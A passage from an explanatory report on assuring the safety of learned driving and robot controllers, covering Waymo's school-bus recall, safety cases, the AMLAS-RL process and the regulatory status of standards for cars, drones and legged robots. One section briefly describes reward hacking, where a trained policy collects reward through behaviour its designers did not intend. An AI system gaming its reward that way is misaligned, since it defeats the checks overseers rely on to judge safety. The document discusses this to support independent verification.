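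The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta documented six, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it "was still in the road", according to the district's letter, quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

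Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing of 10 December 2025, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts the intentions of other road users. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to get out of the way.

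In the filing, Waymo attributes the fault to this combination of a new prediction method and an existing priority. It does not single out the planner or say whether the priority was learned or written by hand. Supporters of a single end-to-end network could cite the case as evidence that separate rules about giving way interact in ways their designers do not foresee. Waymo could reply that its engineers identified the cause within weeks, which is much harder when a system has no distinct predictions or priorities to examine.

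Waymo decided on 30 October to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule. The fix stopped the software from putting the priority vehicle's progress ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. It reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and the recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the behaviour.

When Waymo announced the recall, it also said that it had twelve times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). Some of the videos show human drivers passing school buses alongside the robotaxis, according to Education Week (2026).

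### A different failure after the fix

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements. On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the fix reached every car, an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction in Austin. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"

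The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered no. The car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting.

The car stopped correctly and sent a relevant question to a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer. The recall describes a different failure, so a test of the corrected priority could have passed on the same street with the same bus. The validation layer might not have helped either. If the software accepts the assistant's answer, it no longer treats the bus as an active school bus, and the traffic rule does not apply. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

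More incidents followed. The NTSB also mentions one on 14 January involving a bus for students with special needs, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports one on 25 March. The safety researcher Philip Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

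On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA kept the total confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. A query can lead to another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

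Most incidents came after the fix, so violations continued, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. Suppose the regulator counted incidents over nine school weeks with the faulty release and the 18 school weeks after the fix. If the cars met the same number of stopped buses each week, a fix that halved the violation rate would leave equal numbers of incidents in the two periods. If the cars met twice as many buses a week in the second period, the numbers would be equal even if the fix cut violations per encounter by 75%. Public attention may also have made later incidents more likely to be reported to the regulator.

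The number of times Waymo cars encountered a stopped school bus is missing. NHTSA asked for this number for each vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with the role of remote assistance and the results of Waymo's tests. Comparing violations per encounter before and after 17 November would show how much the fix helped.

### Why the crash rate gave no warning

A crash rate counts only collisions, so it leaves out a car that passes a school bus without hitting a child. The NTSB reports that in January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. That incident counts as an injury crash, while the rate excludes the Austin car that passed a school bus with a student still in the road, even though the outcome could have been far worse if the student had moved slightly differently.

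Encounters with stopped school buses also make up a tiny part of all driving, so injuries there would hardly change Waymo's average injury-crash rate. If all 25 violations documented in Austin and Atlanta had ended in an injury, adding them to Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would raise the rate from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, still about 80% below the human benchmark.

A fleet can therefore have a low average crash rate and still fail often in one uncommon situation. This matters more for a fleet than for human drivers because every car runs the same software, so a faulty release can repeat a mistake such as passing a stopped school bus in every city. A working fix can also reach every car, in this case within 12 days.

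The IIHS comparison could not have revealed the fault because its data end in December 2024, eight months before the release that introduced it. Even a perfect record of stopping for school buses under the earlier software would be weak evidence about the new software, because Waymo changed the prediction method.

### Testing a fix for a rare situation

A company testing such a fix has to count encounters with stopped school buses instead of miles. Under the same zero-event bound, it needs about 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a car illegally passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, and more if a violation occurs. A large fleet can collect this evidence during normal driving, but every failure then happens near real children, so most of the testing has to come before deployment.

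Waymo began deploying the fix six days after deciding on it, following what it calls successful validation. Its engineers had already been working on the change, so testing may have taken longer than six days. The recall filing does not describe the tests.

Rerunning the known incidents with the new software is a sensible start, but it shows only that the fix handles those incidents. A broader test would vary the direction of approach, the position of the bus and the vehicles waiting behind it. The simulated traffic must also react to the car. If other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, the simulation can't show whether a longer wait would make the software classify the car as blocking traffic. Waymo also notes this general limitation of replaying recordings. Staged tests with a real bus would add evidence about whether the sensors recognise its lights and stop arm.

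The test also has to include the remote assistants, because their errors could send a car past a stopped bus even if the software no longer makes its old mistake. Suppose the software makes no mistakes itself but asks for help in one encounter out of ten, and the assistants wrongly tell it to proceed in one request out of 200. The car would then pass one stopped bus in 2,000. Improving the priority rule would not reduce that rate. Waymo would have to improve the question the car asks, the video the assistants see or their training, or require more evidence before the car acts on a "no".

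The fault came from a change to prediction, so Waymo also needs to repeat the school-bus tests whenever it changes any part that affects the decision to wait, even if the school-bus rule is unchanged.

Until a fix is proven, a company can keep its cars away from the conditions that cause the problem. Waymo did this in two other recalls in 2026. After its software let cars drive into standing water on faster roads, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA. After cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving, according to another NHTSA recall notice.

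The Austin school district had asked for a similar restriction in November 2025, with no driverless cars running when buses pick up and drop off students. According to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, the district said Waymo refused, and that another of its cars passed a bus loading students on 1 December, two weeks after the fix reached the whole fleet.

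## Safety cases and approval rules for learned controllers

Waymo judges for itself whether a new version meets its own release criteria. An outside assessor needs to see the reasoning behind such a judgment. A safety case presents that reasoning as a claim about the machine, the evidence for the claim and an argument connecting the two. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) adopts a common definition, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

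### One claim taken apart

Suppose a car with a learned planner drives at up to 20 m/s on wet and dry roads. Its developer claims that the car hits a stationary vehicle in its lane in fewer than ten of every million encounters. The developer might argue that such a collision can happen in only three ways, whose probabilities add up to no more than ten in a million.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Failures allowed per million encounters |
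|---|---|---|
| The car detects the vehicle in time, and its errors in distance and speed stay within stated limits | Recorded drives; staged tests in rain and low sun | 4 |
| The brakes give at least 5 m/s² | Braking tests on every type of surface in the area; a rule that keeps the car off icy roads | 3 |
| The planner brakes in time, or a monitor brakes for it | Tests of the planner; a proof of the monitor's stopping rule; tests with deliberately late plans | 3 |

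The proof in the last row shows that the car stops in time if the monitor brakes at the distance it calculates. The proof assumes that the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² and that the errors in distance and speed stay within their limits. In a safety case, those assumptions become claims that need their own evidence, which the first two rows provide.

The monitor also reduces the amount of testing needed. To show with 95% confidence that the planner and monitor together fail at most three times in a million encounters, the developer would need about a million encounters without a failure. The developer could instead show that the planner brakes late in at most one encounter in 1,000, and that the monitor misses at most three late plans in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives three in a million. Showing each rate with 95% confidence, again with no failures, takes about 3,000 encounters for the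 planner and 1,000 late plans for the monitor.

But those 1,000 plans must resemble the planner's real mistakes. If the developer made the plans by delaying good ones, they leave out cases where one mistake misleads both components, such as a wrong prediction that a parked lorry is about to move off.

An assessor should also ask whether three causes are enough. A remote assistant who wrongly tells the car to proceed would be a fourth.

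### Six stages for reinforcement learning

AMLAS is a process for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. Its data requirements suit networks that learn from a fixed set of examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, which adapts the process to policies that learn by trial and error.

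| Stage | What the developers must produce |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that engineers can train and test against |
| 3. Data management | Justified data requirements; plans for training, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Model learning | The policy, a development log and internal test results |
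| 5. Verification | Results and a log from a separate team |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system and a log of erroneous behaviour |

At each stage, the developers also fill in a template for part of the safety argument. If the policy does not meet a requirement, they return to an earlier stage.

At stage 2, engineers usually cannot label a single action as safe or unsafe, because the outcome depends on the actions that follow. The requirements therefore describe sequences of behaviour. Engineers also identify requirements that conflict with the policy's main goal, because a reward function is likely to handle these badly.

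At stage 3, the simulator replaces the dataset. Its physics must be accurate, its scenes must cover the operating environment and its sensor inputs must match those of the real machine. Training must also cover the different parts of the state space in suitable proportions. Under these requirements, MonoRace's simulator would have needed to produce realistic errors in the vision-based state estimate, but it did not model them accurately.

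A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while they work, so they cannot tune the policy to the final tests.

The reward function goes into the development log at stage 4. Imrie and colleagues do not accept a high reward as sufficient evidence of safety, because a policy can collect reward through behaviour its designers did not want, which is known as reward hacking. The verification team has to measure safety in other ways and look for situations that might expose such behaviour.

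### A delivery vehicle that failed its targeted tests

Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. Its policy received 48 range-sensor readings and set the speeds of the left and right wheels. The vehicle had to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones. The reward function gave credit for progress towards the goal and subtracted 0.1 for each time step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

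| | Reached the goal | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | at most 20 in any mission | at most 10% |
| Developers' 1,000 random missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers' 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

In missions with random starts, the vehicle appeared to meet all three requirements. When it started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle, it failed the first two, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to stage 3. The example supports using a separate verification team, because that team's targeted test found a weakness hidden by the averages over random starts.

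Even the passing results are weak evidence. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 missions is compatible with a true rate from 57 to 63%, so it does not establish that the rate is at least 60%. The limit of 20 time steps in unsafe zones should apply to every mission, but the team compared it with an average. If 70% of missions spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and the other 30% spent 41, the average would be about 16, yet nearly a third of missions would break the limit. The reward does not reflect the limit either, because it penalizes the 21st step the same as the first.

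For model checking, the verifiers ran 5,000 more simulated missions and used the results to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle. A program then calculated the chance of each outcome in that model. The model summarises the simulated behaviour for engineers to analyse, but it does not prove how the network responds to every input.

The write-up also contains errors. As printed, the reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision would earn 10 points. The printed condition for reaching the goal in at least 60% of missions uses the code for a collision. The results fit the intended formulas, so the software was probably correct, but an assessor would have to check it to be sure.

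Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, so the example does not test how the method handles the sim-to-real gap. They plan a demonstration with a physical robot. The vehicle also did not reach stage 6 of AMLAS-RL, where runtime monitoring must log the sequences of states and actions that lead to failures. Engineers could use this log to find the cause of a crash and then repair the system by adding a shield that overrides the policy.

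### Which rules are law

Most documents relevant to learned planners are voluntary or still drafts. The table gives their status in December 2026. EASA and the FAA are the European and US aviation regulators.

| Document | Machines | Status | Treatment of learned planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU type-approval rules for automated driving | Cars | Law | Cover the whole driving system |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Cars | Adopted by a UN forum, not yet in force | Technology-neutral |
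| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Cars | Adopted, binding only through national law | Technology-neutral |
| ISO 21448 | Cars | Voluntary | Covers shortcomings of any driving function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Cars | Voluntary | Covers AI in general |
| UL 4600 | Cars and other autonomous products | Voluntary | Includes machine learning and planning |
| EASA's proposed AI specifications | Aircraft, including drones | Draft | Leave out reinforcement learning |
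| EASA's concept paper, Issue 03 | Aircraft, including drones | Draft guidance | Includes reinforcement learning |
| FAA's AI roadmap | Aircraft, including drones | Plan | Covers machine learning in general |
| ASTM F3269 | Aircraft, including drones | Voluntary | Covers any complex function |
| ISO 25785-1 | Legged and balancing robots | Draft | Published summary doesn't mention learning |

### Cars

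An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers a system that works as built but is not good enough, such as a planner that misjudges the grip on a wet road. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case as a whole. Liu and colleagues argue that all of these focus on the vehicle and its components and do not adequately assess how it behaves among other road users, a gap their own driving tests address.

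On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted two related sets of rules for automated driving. One of them, Regulation No. 185, belongs to an agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to the United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and governments can object within six months of the notice. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

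Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Member countries must consider adopting it and explain in writing if they cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley says the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

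Under these rules, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, define the conditions in which the car may drive itself and submit a safety case. It must also record data and report safety problems once the cars are in use. Gardner (2026), a lawyer, notes that no single type of test is enough, so the evidence must combine simulation, controlled tests and real driving. As Sidley explains, the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible, and authorities may ask for more tests.

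The rules set no maximum crash rate. They rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves it to manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard.

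One manufacturer might compare its cars with average human crash rates, which include drunk and distracted drivers, while another might use a model of an attentive driver reacting to a sudden cut-in. A planner could pass the first comparison but fail the second.

Neither Sidley nor Gardner mentions a requirement specific to neural networks, but the general requirements still raise hard questions for learned planners. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, lists obeying traffic rules and reacting properly to priority vehicles among the behaviours the draft covered. The Waymo release that passed stopped school buses put a priority vehicle's progress ahead of a traffic rule. A safety case would need to show how the planner meets each requirement and how it resolves such conflicts between them.

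The EU has binding type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles (published on EUR-Lex). Britain has the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, but the government still had to develop detailed regulations under it as of July 2026, according to Gardner. The US had no comparable federal regulation as of March 2026, according to Sidley, though a bill before Congress would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles.

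### Drones

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed AI specifications for systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Unmanned Airspace reports that the specifications apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later. They therefore do not cover a drone that flies without human supervision, or one that uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

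In June, EASA (2026) opened for comment draft guidance that begins to fill both gaps by adding RL and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists questions to ask applicants, including what the system should not be used for, whether its tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will detect a decline in performance. Regulators should also decide which evidence they can review themselves and which needs independent assessment.

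The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that have finished learning from systems that continue to learn in service. MonoRace's fixed policy is in the first group, while a drone that adjusts its dynamics model in flight is in the second. Tests before take-off cover only the starting weights of a drone that keeps learning, so its safety case also needs limits on what it may learn.

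ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard, describes runtime assurance for aircraft functions that are too complex to verify fully. A monitor checks the complex function and switches to a simpler, trusted one when necessary. When the complex function is a learned planner, this arrangement is a form of safety filter, and a bad state estimate can defeat it as it can other safety filters.

### Legged robots

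Cutting the power usually makes a fixed robot arm safe, but a balancing humanoid may fall on someone nearby. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, points out that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed or stable without active balancing. BSI, the British standards body, lists the resulting gaps for industrial sites. One standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, another for industrial robots does not cover the risks from robots that move around, and a third does not cover industrial settings.

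ISO 25785-1 would cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, including those with two or four legs. According to ISO, it had reached the committee-draft stage, at which national experts comment on the text. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt it as a European standard.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid that helps in a home. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls. The published summary covers hazards from intended use and foreseeable misuse, but doesn't mention learned policies, retraining or simulation evidence. A second part will deal with how companies integrate the robots into particular applications. General machinery and workplace-safety laws apply, but while the standard is unfinished, assessors have no agreed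 test for a learned walking policy.

### Persuasive paperwork

The developer chooses the claim, the argument and most of the evidence in its own safety case, and profits if the assessor accepts it. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its cars are safe enough. The European Transport Safety Council objected to draft vehicle-approval rules, arguing that regulators should set acceptable levels of safety and manufacturers should show that they meet those levels.

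In 2006 a fire destroyed a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The review also blamed the independent adviser, so an outside assessor needs the time, access and authority to reject the case.

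Assessors can also collect evidence that the developer did not choose. The driving tests by Liu and colleagues, for example, require no access to a car's software. AMLAS-RL uses a separate verification team for a similar purpose within a project, though the team's members may still work for the developer. An assessor who can inspect the software as well as test the car is more likely to find out whether a failure will recur elsewhere.

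UL 4600 calls for measurable indicators that developers track against the claims in the safety case, which makes it harder to keep defending a claim once the evidence contradicts it. Suppose a company claims that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses. If they illegally pass 12 in 5,000 encounters, the claim is very probably false, because a fleet exactly at the limit would have less than a 1% chance of 12 or more violations.

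Such indicators need the right denominator, which for the school-bus claim is the number of school-bus encounters rather than miles driven. Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven, use of remote assistance and whether a car was operating outside its approved conditions.

Monitoring in service can also reveal that an assumption in the safety case was wrong. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a vehicle-engineering company, proposes an approval process that includes checking for such errors and finding where repairs are needed. Developers have to revisit the case before releasing new software, because a change to one part, such as Waymo's change to prediction, can undermine a claim about another.

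A UN working group plans to submit final drafts of further amendments to the automated-driving rules by January 2029. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan could state in advance when a company must suspend part of its service, a decision that was left to Waymo in Austin.
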